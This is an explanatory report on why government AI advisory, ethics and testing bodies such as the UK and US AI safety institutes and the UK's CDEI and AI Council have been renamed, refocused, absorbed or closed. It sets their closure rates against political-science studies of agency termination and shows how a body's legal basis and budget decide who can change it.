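# Why government AI advisory and safety bodies keep being renamed, refocused or disbanded

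## What these bodies are and what can happen to them

Government AI advisory and safety bodies are public organisations that study artificial intelligence, advise ministers about it or test it. Most have no power to regulate it. Governments have been founding these bodies since about 2017, and have renamed, redirected, merged or closed many of them. The American one, for example, began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It has always been part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its official list of tasks barely changed between the second name and the third.

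A new name can therefore mean a great deal or next to nothing, depending on what happens to the work.

### Ethics centres, advisory councils and testing institutes

An ethics centre is a public body that studies the social and ethical effects of data and AI and advises on them. Britain set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018. Its original purpose, according to Slaughter and May's *This is not a drill*, was to find ways for the country to gain as much as possible from data and AI. Its staff surveyed public attitudes, worked on transparency about the algorithms that public bodies use, and promoted AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that a system works as its makers expect. The staff was small, equivalent to about 33 full-time people in spring 2024, according to a minister's written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and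 Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025). A board of outside experts advised the staff. The centre could publish guidance and recommendations, but nobody had to follow them.

An advisory council is a group of mostly outside experts whom a government appoints to advise it. The UK government's *AI Council* describes the British example as a "non-statutory expert committee of independent members". "Non-statutory" means that no Act of Parliament created it. Members served fixed terms of up to three years, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). They advised on defence, data ethics, skills and regulation, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology credited them with a key role in the National AI Strategy. Such a council comments and makes recommendations, but it does not run tests or enforce rules, and its influence depends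 on whether ministers want its advice.

A testing institute is a public body whose researchers and engineers evaluate advanced AI models, usually by voluntary agreement with the developers. They set a model tasks and measure what it can do. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) described the earliest three, in the UK, the US and Japan, as governmental, technical and focused on safety. The UK institute's early evaluations tested whether a model could help with cyberattacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, or carry out sequences of actions on its own in ways that people might struggle to control. They also tested whether users could get round the model's safeguards. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the UK institute hired Geoffrey Irving, known for work on having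 AI systems debate each other so that people can judge their answers.

A testing institute cannot do its work without access to the models, which it has to request from developers. CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The agreements built on earlier partnerships, whose terms the parties had renegotiated to fit directives from the commerce secretary. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate partly because those that refuse may face compulsory rules later.

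A regulator, by contrast, can compel companies to comply. The EU AI Office, which the European Commission launched in early 2024, regulates AI across the EU market under the EU's AI Act. It also has an AI safety unit and joins the testing institutes at international meetings, so it does much of what a testing institute does, but with legal powers. Araujo and colleagues argued that a small expert body without such powers could move fast and would avoid the political complications of regulating a large industry. Their argument about speed has held up better than the one about politics, since the two leading institutes both had new names and new political instructions within nineteen months of their founding.

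### The founding wave of 2023 and 2024

Most testing institutes date from the year after the first international AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British prototype began slightly earlier as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which others build products. Ministers gave the taskforce an initial £100 million and, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid pandemic. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then secured promises of access to unreleased models from the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* treats this as the moment the idea of safety institutes gained momentum. The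 taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. On 2 November, during the summit, the government announced an AI Safety Institute, according to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026). The US announced its own institute at the same time. A new executive order from President Biden, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts, required developers of the most advanced systems to report training runs and safety tests to the government. Japan followed with an institute in February 2024. By October of that year, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a testing institute or something like one.

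The sequence of events suggests why the institute model spread so quickly. The declaration that governments signed at Bletchley located the most serious risks in AI models whose capabilities "are not fully understood". Those governments needed expertise of their own, since the people who best understood the models worked for the companies selling them. Britain had a ready-made and cheap way to provide it. A body that cannot compel anybody can usually start work without new legislation. The US institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre. The summits also supplied dates for announcements. At Seoul in May 2024 governments signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and in November ten members held the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, as EOC's *First meeting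 of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* records. Membership gave a country a place in joint work on research, guidance and a first shared testing exercise. Some members sent other government offices, so an institute was not required, but having one made it easy to be invited.

### Six kinds of change

A rename is a change of official name, whether or not the work changes. The third American name is close to a pure case. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). "Super Intelligence" became the federal government's preferred term in official documents, as Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported, and the centre soon had a name to match. Its tasks stayed put. The list that accompanied the second name, in the U.S.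 Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), has six items:

- guidelines on security and help for industry with voluntary standards;
- voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assessments of American and adversary systems and of the international competition;
- searches for back doors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
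- coordination with other federal agencies;
- representation of US interests abroad, against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six items in the same order in November 2026. The wording was almost the same, but "SI" had replaced "AI" and the mentions of one NIST laboratory were gone.

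A list of tasks shows only what a body intends to do, however, and a few months earlier the same centre had kept its old name while doing less work. Hollowing out means keeping a body in existence while it loses staff, leadership, money, publications or independence. In August 2026, when the centre was still CAISI, members of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. By November it had no permanent director, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Sixteen days after that report, the centre still asked for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its user, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But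 a draft on methods does not replace the test results on named models that Congress had asked about.

Refocusing changes the risks or tasks that a body has to work on, often but not always along with its name. Singapore's Digital Trust Centre opened in June 2022, according to CFG's *The AI Safety Institute Network*, and in 2024 the government refocused it on AI safety and evaluation without renaming it. Araujo and colleagues could not establish how far its work had changed. CAISI may be another example. In March 2026 its chief of staff presented a list of focus areas (NIST, 2026) that began with the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy, which was not among its six tasks from the year before. This may only have been a change in emphasis, since the centre evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 the following month.

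Sources sometimes disagree about whether a refocus broadened or narrowed a body's remit. When the UK institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, the government put national security and criminal misuse at the centre of its mission. OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) records a broader mandate, with cyber threats added to the testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes the same change as a narrowing that removed civil society's concerns from the remit. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can add some risks to a remit while dropping others.

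Absorption is the loss of a body's separate board, brand or leadership as it becomes an ordinary unit of a ministry, though its work may continue. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The UK government said the change would "more accurately reflect its mission" in *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024), and a minister later told Parliament in a written answer that the unit's remit had not changed with the name. Eleven months after the renaming, the ministry ended the unit as a separate organisation by dividing its teams among other units, as the unit announced in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). Ministers also dropped the separate branding of the Office for AI, a policy unit in the same ministry, in February 2024, UKAuthority reported.

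A body lapses when its term or charter runs out and nobody renews it. The UK's AI Council held its last meeting on 21 June 2023. Its members' terms were ending, so no minister had to dismiss them. The government said it would set up a wider group of expert advisers to cover AI among other subjects.

Abolition is a deliberate decision to close a body or dismiss its members. It can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from a lapse, because letting a term expire is also a decision. The ethics centre's advisory board ended in September 2023. The government explained, in Parallel Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023), that the members had fixed terms and that the centre would now draw on a broader pool of expertise. Computer Weekly described the government as disbanding the board. It reported that the interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, had suspected the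 end was coming but said "there was no conversation with me" before the decision. Legally the board lapsed, but Lawrence's account makes it seem like an abolition. The centre carried on with its staff in place and was renamed five months later.

### A timeline of fifteen bodies

Fifteen bodies follow in order of founding, including those that have kept their name and role. "None known" means no rename, refocus, merger or closure on record by December 2026.

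| Country | Body | Founded | What happened | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Office for AI | 2018 | Absorption: end of separate branding | 2024 |
| UK | Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | Rename to Responsible Technology Adoption Unit; then absorption | 2024; 2025 |
| UK | Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | Lapse, or abolition on its interim chair's account | 2023 |
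| UK | AI Council | 2019 | Lapse | 2023 |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre | 2022 | Refocus: new role as national AI safety institute | 2024 |
| UK | Foundation Model Taskforce | 2023 | Rename to Frontier AI Taskforce; then conversion into the AI Safety Institute | 2023 |
| UK | AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Rename to AI Security Institute, with refocus | 2025 |
| US | AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Rename to CAISI, with refocus; partial hollowing out and rename to CAISSI | 2025; 2026 |
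| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | None known | – |
| EU | AI Office | 2024 | None known | – |
| France | AI Evaluation Center | 2024 | None known | – |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | None known | – |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | None known | – |
| International | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | Rename to International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with refocus | 2025 |
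| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | None known | – |

All eight bodies that date from before 2024 have changed in some way, while six of the seven younger ones have not. Age may explain the difference, but so may nationality, because six of the eight older bodies are British and the British government reorganised its whole approach to AI twice in that period, under two different parties. Fifteen cases, chosen partly because their histories are well documented, are not enough to separate the two effects.

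The younger bodies appear stable, but the evidence is limited. Japan, France, Canada, South Korea and the EU were all still members of the international network when it dropped "safety" from its title in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. India's institute is harder to track, and the date of its announcement, 30 January 2025, comes from a personal website, veda.ng. Governments usually issue a press release when they rename or merge a body, but not when they hollow one out. The trouble at the American centre became widely known because legislators asked about missing reports and former officials talked to a journalist. A smaller, less closely watched institute could lose its director or its budget and still have "none known" beside its name.

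## How often government bodies of any kind are closed or reorganised

All eight bodies in the timeline that predate 2024 have changed in some way, but governments reorganise public bodies of every kind, and many disappear within a couple of decades. Studies of the United States and Britain by political scientists put the share of bodies that end each year at from 0.3% to more than 7%, depending mostly on which bodies they counted and what they treated as an ending. AI bodies are young and few of them began with a statute, so the higher figures are the better comparison, and by that standard AI bodies have closed at about the normal rate. The two leading testing institutes have changed their names very often, but none of these studies gives a normal rate for renaming.

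### Kaufman and Lewis on American agencies

The best-known early count is Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976). Kaufman, a political scientist, listed 175 agencies that existed inside the US executive departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them still existed in 1973. He concluded that agencies seldom die.

An annual rate makes this result easier to compare with others. If the risk of closure is the same every year, the share of agencies still alive after t years is

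S(t) = exp(−ht)

Here h is the hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an agency existing at the start of a year will end during it. The exponential function, exp, means that the same fraction of the remaining agencies ends each year. For Kaufman's agencies, S(50) is 148/175, or 0.846. The natural logarithm of 0.846 is −0.168, so 50h is 0.168 and h is 0.0034. About 0.3% of the remaining agencies ended each year, and at that rate it would take 207 years for half of them to end.

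Lewis (2002) reports a very different figure in *The Politics of Agency Termination*. Lewis used the federal government's official directory, which has an appendix of abolished agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) no longer existed. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* also gives 59%, but Lewis's article prints 62%.

These agencies started in different years, so there is no single value of t to put into the formula. The usual solution is to divide the number of endings by the number of agency-years, where an agency-year is one agency existing for one calendar year. Lewis's data has 251 endings in 6,550 agency-years, a rate of 3.8% a year. At that rate, half of a group of agencies would be gone after 18 years, and about 26 of Kaufman's 175 agencies would have lasted until 1973. 148 actually did.

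Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of agencies. An agency that Congress founded in 1930 and closed in 1950 was missing in both of Kaufman's years, so its death went uncounted. The agencies on the 1923 list had also come through their early years already, while others of the same age had not. Lewis criticised the sample for this bias towards durable agencies. He also pointed out that Kaufman looked only inside the executive departments, where earlier research suggested that agencies were safer than independent ones. (Lewis gives Kaufman's total as 421 agencies, but that number includes those founded after 1923 and still alive in 1973. Only the original 175 could have counted as deaths.)

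Estimates of how often agencies close also depend on what counts as a closure. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. He counted the National Biological Service as terminated when it stopped being a separate agency in the mid-1990s, although most of its staff and work moved to the US Geological Survey. He did not count agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger one. Kaufman looked for agencies of 1923 that he could still find in 1973, so a bureau that had moved or taken on different duties could still count as a survivor.

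The two studies also cover different periods. According to Lewis, agencies from before 1933 were more likely to be based on a statute. He found that an agency based on a statute was about half as likely to end in a given year as one based on executive action, whereas Kaufman had found no such difference. Lewis also found that an agency's risk of ending was 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when it was founded, and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress.

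### How risk changes with age and with the budget

An agency's risk of closure changes as it ages, which an average rate doesn't show. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued that the risk is highest a little while after an agency is created. Many scholars had assumed, following Anthony Downs's *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), that an agency is most fragile when it is new and becomes safer as it gains clients and allies.

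Their mathematical model starts with a politician who has created an agency without knowing how competent or loyal it will be. The politician learns from rare pieces of bad news, such as a scandal or a visible failure, and each one raises the estimate of how much trouble the agency will cause. Because closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, and waiting brings more information, the politician should wait until the expected losses exceed the cost of closure by some margin. Hardly any agency can produce enough bad news to reach that threshold in its first year, but the worst ones reach it within several years. Those that remain are mostly better, and some never reach it. The risk of closure should therefore start near zero, rise to a single peak and then fall.

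Carpenter and Lewis tested this on a revised version of the same data, with 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. In the raw figures, the risk of ending peaked at about age five. Models that accounted for party control, war, unemployment and legal basis put the peak between five and twelve years, and with a more flexible model they could not distinguish year two from year five. The exact age is therefore uncertain, and their article gives five years in its abstract and twelve in its conclusion. But the data did not fit a constant risk, or one that falls steadily from the start. A similar pattern would appear if agencies' original supporters lost power after a few years, but the peak remained in models that accounted for changes of party control.

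All the AI bodies in the timeline are less than nine years old, and most are between two and four. They are at or near the age when American agencies have been most likely to close.

Agencies were less likely to be closed when the federal deficit was large, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Carpenter and Lewis's explanation is that closing an agency takes money and effort, because the government has to pay for severance and relocation, win over the agency's defenders, and find somebody else to do any work the law still requires. They estimate that an agency's chance of lasting 50 years was more than 15 percentage points higher if deficits were high throughout its life than if public finances were more comfortable. High deficits would protect a small testing institute less, since closing an office of a dozen people costs very little.

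The Office of Technology Assessment, the closest American precedent for an AI advisory body, did not fit the age pattern. It advised Congress on the effects of science and technology, and was 23 years old when Congress closed it in 1995. Republican leaders said they were cutting spending. According to Carpenter and Lewis, many Republicans also resented the office's expansion into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The expansion had not hurt the office while Democrats controlled Congress.

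### British bodies

British studies show higher rates. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, followed 723 arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008. Such bodies work at some distance from ministers and include regulators, grant-giving councils, tribunals and expert committees. They recorded 420 endings in 5,713 agency-years, or 7.4% a year, and the median age of the bodies that ended was ten years.

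Part of the difference from the American figure again comes from definitions. Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers, absorptions, splits and replacements as endings, as well as closures. They reasoned that credibility belongs to a particular named organisation with a track record, and that its successor has to earn trust again even if the policy stays the same. For instance, when the government merged the Apple and Pear Research Council into a larger horticultural body in 2003, they counted the council as terminated and the larger body as a survivor.

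The British data also included advisory bodies, which Lewis had left out. These made up 47% of the agency-years and push the British rate up, because bodies with executive tasks had about 46% less risk of ending in a given year than advisory ones.

The last two columns of this table apply the survival formula to each study's own counts, as if the risk were constant.

| Study | Bodies | Period | Ended | Rate per year | Time for half to end |
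|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies that existed in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 27 | 0.3% | 207 years |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies founded after 1945 | 1946–1997 | 251 | 3.8% | 18 years |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 of the same, without temporary agencies | 1946–1997 | 227 | 3.6% | 19 years |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK arm's-length bodies | 1985–2008 | 420 | 7.4% | 9 years |

British researchers disagree with the Americans, and to some extent with each other, about the effect of politics. Greasley and Hanretty found that whether a government's opponents had founded a body had almost no effect on whether the government closed it. They had expected a large effect, because a British government with a majority faces few obstacles. *The Politics of Agency Death*, by James, Petrovsky and colleagues, studied a different kind of body, the executive agency. These agencies carry out government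 tasks with their own staff, within a policy and funding framework set by a ministry, as Civil Service World's *One step forward, two steps back* explains. Between 1989 and 2012, ministers tended to close agencies that previous ministers had created, and did so more when an agency attracted a lot of media attention.

Both findings can be true because a new minister often comes from the same party as the last one, so a study that compares the political positions of governments can miss a habit of individual ministers. James and colleagues also tested whether poor results explained the closures, using data on each agency's lifespan and its performance against its targets. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close, and replacement agencies did no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that depended less on money voted by Parliament were somewhat less likely to close.

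British reorganisations also tend to come in waves, which an average annual rate conceals. In October 2010 a new coalition government published plans for 901 public bodies. *Agency termination in the UK* (O'Leary, 2015) reports that 192 were to stop being public bodies, 118 were to merge into 57, and 171 were to be reformed. Only 56 of the 192 had closed by January 2012. The same review covered bodies founded in 1975 and in 2005, and older bodies did only slightly better.

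Advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive the review than others. O'Leary's explanation is that they were easier to abolish, because most had no staff or offices of their own and few had beneficiaries who would fight for them. Often the government kept the experts and turned the committee into a panel inside a ministry. Official counts put the number of advisory bodies of this type in Britain at 1,485 in 1979, 610 in 1997 and 279 in 2011. Devolution and loose use of the category explain part of the fall, and net totals do not show how many bodies closed. Even so, the end of the UK's AI Council after four years looks fairly ordinary against this background.

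### How often the UK institute and the US centre change their names

The UK institute has existed for 3.1 years, from 2 November 2023 to early December 2026, and has changed its name once. The US centre is almost exactly as old and has changed its name twice. That is an average of about one name change per body every two years.

The rate of renaming depends on where the count begins. If the UK institute and the taskforce it grew out of are counted as one organisation, that organisation has had three new names in about 3.6 years, or 0.83 a year. O'Leary describes a similar problem with older British bodies. The Child Maintenance and Enforcement Commission of 2008 took over many of the functions and staff of the Child Support Agency, so it could be counted as either a new body or an old one with a new name.

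Three renames in 6.2 years are also too few to give a precise rate. If renames happen at random and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from one a decade to 1.4 a year. Even that range is too narrow, because the British and American institutes are well known partly for having changed their names. Japan's institute is only three months younger and has kept its original name. Adding the institutes or AI offices of Japan, France, Canada, South Korea, India and the EU brings the total to about 20 years of existence, with no further renames on record. That lowers the rate to about 15% a year, or one rename every seven years for each body.

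Neither figure is comparable with Lewis's 3.8%, because Lewis deliberately excluded simple renames. The UK institute and the US centre would not count as terminated under his rules, since each stayed in the same parent organisation. Greasley and Hanretty mention a new name among the events that can destroy a body's reputation, but their six kinds of ending do not include a change of name alone. The fair comparison would be with the rate at which other small government offices change their names, which none of these studies measured.

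### Whether AI bodies close unusually often

Closures are easier to compare. The fifteen bodies in the timeline have existed for a combined total of about 49 years. Four have ended in the broad British sense: the Office for AI, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the centre's advisory board, and the AI Council. That is 8% a year, compared with Greasley and Hanretty's rate of 7.4%, which would give 3.6 endings. Counting the taskforce's conversion raises the total to five, or 10% a year.

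Lewis's narrower rules give a similar result. They exclude advisory and multilateral bodies, which leaves about 38 years of existence and an expected 1.5 closures. The expected number should be slightly higher for AI bodies because of their legal basis. Agencies without a statute made up about half of the American agency-years and faced about twice the risk of the others, so their rate was nearer 5% a year, which would mean about two closures. The actual number is one or two, depending on whether the Office for AI's loss of its separate branding counts as a closure.

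The rate is higher for Britain alone. All the endings were British, and the British bodies had existed for a combined total of only about 25 years, which gives a rate of 16% a year even without the taskforce. At the normal British rate, one would expect fewer than two endings, and four or more would happen by chance about 12% of the time. That is weak evidence, and it is weaker still because the four cases were not independent. The advisory board belonged to the ethics centre, and the same ministry was responsible for all four bodies by the time they ended. Two of the four were also advisory groups, the type that British governments close most readily.

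The US centre has survived despite facing a higher risk of termination than most agencies. In 2025 it had no statute of its own, the president was from a different party than the president when it began, and the new president's party controlled Congress. Lewis's estimates imply that an agency in this position has about three times the average risk of termination, or roughly 11% a year. Applying them to the centre is an extrapolation, because his data leave out research bodies and offices too small for the government's directory. At 11% a year, an agency has about an 80% chance of lasting two years, so the centre's survival is not very surprising.

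Counts of closures also miss changes to what a surviving body does. Britain's Food Standards Agency began work in 2000, after a decade of food scares had damaged confidence in the ministry then responsible for both food safety and farmers' interests. When a new government came to power in 2010, the press reported that it was considering abolishing the agency. Greasley and Hanretty recount that the agency survived, but ministers took back responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what the label says. Horse meat was later found in ready meals sold as beef, and both the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee connected the scandal with the 2010 changes.

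## How the legal basis and the budget decide who can change a body

A body's legal basis determines who can change it and how many other people have to agree. Most AI bodies rest on a decision that one minister or department head can reverse in a day. If a statute creates the body, neither can rename or close it alone, but the statute does not guarantee it a budget, a director or an audience. Nor does a statute always protect a body's responsibilities. The Food Standards Agency was created by statute, and ministers still took over part of its work in 2010.

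### Announcements, orders, departmental decisions and charters

A minister's announcement is the easiest basis to undo. A British minister can create, rename, redirect or close a unit inside a ministry without a vote, because the unit has no legal existence apart from the ministry. The UK institute is in this position, as were the Office for AI, the ethics centre and the AI Council. The ministry announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Parliament ten days later in a written statement, repeated in the House of Lords version, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Parliament had been in recess for most of that time, so the delay was not unusual, but a written statement involves no debate or vote. The budget gives MPs little more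 control, because they approve spending for the ministry as a whole and never vote on the institute's share.

An executive order is a written instruction from the US president to the federal government. Congress does not vote on it, and the next president can revoke it. Orders work quickly. President Trump issued *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) on 29 September, and by the following afternoon NIST had changed the title of its general AI page, which dates from 2017, to *Super intelligence*. An order can also give a department new work. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws.

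But a president cannot change a law or create a budget by order. Trump's September order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*) and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches and official titles but kept the old term in legal language (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Another of Trump's orders, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House), ends with the standard condition that agencies carry it out "subject to the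 availability of appropriations", meaning money that Congress has voted.

The US centre's legal basis is a decision by the Commerce Department, which set it up as an institute inside NIST. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute survived because the order had not created it. The departmental basis also allowed the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to rename and redirect it five months later, and to share control of it. In spring 2026 he invited two White House officials to help manage the centre, according to a report in The Information relayed by Reuters in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

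Departmental decisions get slightly more scrutiny than executive orders. For years, the annual spending law that covers the Commerce Department has required it to give the appropriations committees 15 days' notice before shifting money to reorganise or rename an office. The committees can object, but the law does not require them to vote on the change.

A charter sets out an advisory council's purpose and term. Charters of US federal advisory committees normally run for two years, so an official can end a committee by not renewing its charter.

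### Statutes and treaties

Only a legislature can repeal or amend a statute. Doing so usually takes months of committee work and votes in two chambers, which gives opponents time to organise. A minister who dislikes a statutory body can still appoint a weak leader, leave posts empty or ask for a smaller budget.

Treaties are even harder to change, because several governments have to agree on the new text and then ratify it. But any one government can usually leave on its own. No AI testing institute is based on a treaty. The closest equivalent is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. It provides for regular meetings of its member states but not for a laboratory, and a state can leave with about three months' notice. The international network of institutes began with a non-binding statement of intent.

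The table places the main AI bodies on this scale, starting with the instruments that are easiest to undo.

| Instrument | Who can change the body | How fast | Scrutiny | AI bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial announcement | One minister | A day | Statement to parliament | UK institute; Canada's institute |
| Executive order | The president | A day | None beforehand; courts can review legality | President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology |
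| Departmental decision | The head of the department, or the European Commission | Days or weeks | In the US, notice to spending committees | US centre; EU AI Office as an organisation |
| Charter | The official who renews it | Ends on a set date | Public notice | US federal advisory committees |
| Statute | The legislature | Months or years | Committees, debate, votes | EU AI Office's duties; South Korea's institute |
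| Treaty | Member governments together | Years | Ratification in each country | None |

In each of the first three rows, one person or office can act alone, so the rows differ less than their order suggests. The president's council has more political weight than most bodies lower in the table, and Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it, according to ABC News. But the council still depends on an order that he or a successor can withdraw.

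### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office appears twice in the table because it has two legal bases. The European Commission created the office by its own decision in January 2024, as part of the department that handles digital policy. The AI Act, an EU regulation passed later that year, then made the Commission responsible for supervising companies that make general-purpose AI models and required it to do this through the office. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

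The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission, not as a separate agency. The Commission could therefore rename the office or merge it with another unit on its own. It could not drop the office's duties, because they come from a regulation that only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, can amend. The US centre had no such duties in law in 2026, so it could stop publishing test results while its list of tasks stayed almost the same.

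In November 2025 the Commission proposed expanding the office's duties and powers through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The office would become the sole supervisor of AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission needed the agreement of Parliament and the Council, and the negotiations ran into 2026, whereas Lutnick had changed the American centre's remit with a single statement.

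The regulation does not make the office independent of the Commission. The office's staff are Commission officials, and the Commission decides how many to assign and how hard to press a company. An unsympathetic Commission could severely weaken the office without amending the regulation.

### Attempts to write the US centre into law

Members of Congress began trying to establish the American institute in law before it first changed its name. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act in July 2024, and the House Science Committee approved Jay Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act that September. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025, so the institute had no statutory basis when the administration changed.

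Obernolte, a California Republican, had also co-led a bipartisan House task force on AI, and MeriTalk reports that the new effort to codify the centre builds on the task force's recommendations. The first version in 2026 was section 102 of a much larger draft bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which Obernolte wrote with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Overriding state laws is far more controversial than codifying an office of a dozen people, which may be why Obernolte also put the centre into a separate bill.

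That bill is H.R. 9363, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), introduced on 18 June. Five Republicans and two Democrats co-sponsored it, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House Science Committee advanced it unanimously on 25 June, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports.

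A draft of the bill dated 16 June would protect a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" by requiring the commerce secretary to maintain it inside NIST. The centre would test frontier models for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under voluntary agreements, and would assess foreign systems. Every year the secretary would have to report to one committee in each chamber on the centre's budget, goals and staff shortages. The secretary could study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department, but would have to send the study to Congress.

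Under the draft, the secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. So the rapid turnover of directors in 2026 and the halt in publishing test results would both have been legal under it. The centre would have no regulatory power, and no government could use information a developer shared with it to regulate that developer. This might encourage companies to cooperate, but it would also limit what the centre could do about a dangerous result.

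The section of the draft that creates the centre would also expire five years after enactment. If the law were signed in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, under the next president, and Congress would have to pass another law to keep the centre's statutory basis.

A statute would also fix the centre's legal name, which would be its fourth name. Federal law still refers to the Department of Defense, although Trump's 2025 order lets it call itself the Department of War. Official documents now use both names: the White House's order on advanced AI charges its publication costs to the Department of War, while under the House draft the centre's director would consult the Secretary of Defense. If the bill passed, the centre could probably still use "Super Intelligence" on its website, but its legal name would contain "AI".

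The committee did not settle how much money the centre should get. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop (2026) reported.

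None of these statements provides any money. An authorisation permits Congress to spend up to a set amount, but a separate appropriation, usually annual, must supply the money. For fiscal 2026 Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre, in Roll Call's words, which sets a ceiling but guarantees no minimum. If H.R. 9363 passed and appropriators did nothing more, the centre would have a statutory basis for five years and the same small budget.

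On 23 July, Obernolte and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin put forward a third proposal, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive, describing what appears to be the same bill, reports that it would write the centre into law and have it certify the auditors. That could protect the centre better than a list of tasks would, because companies would need certified auditors to comply with the law and would notice if the centre stopped working.

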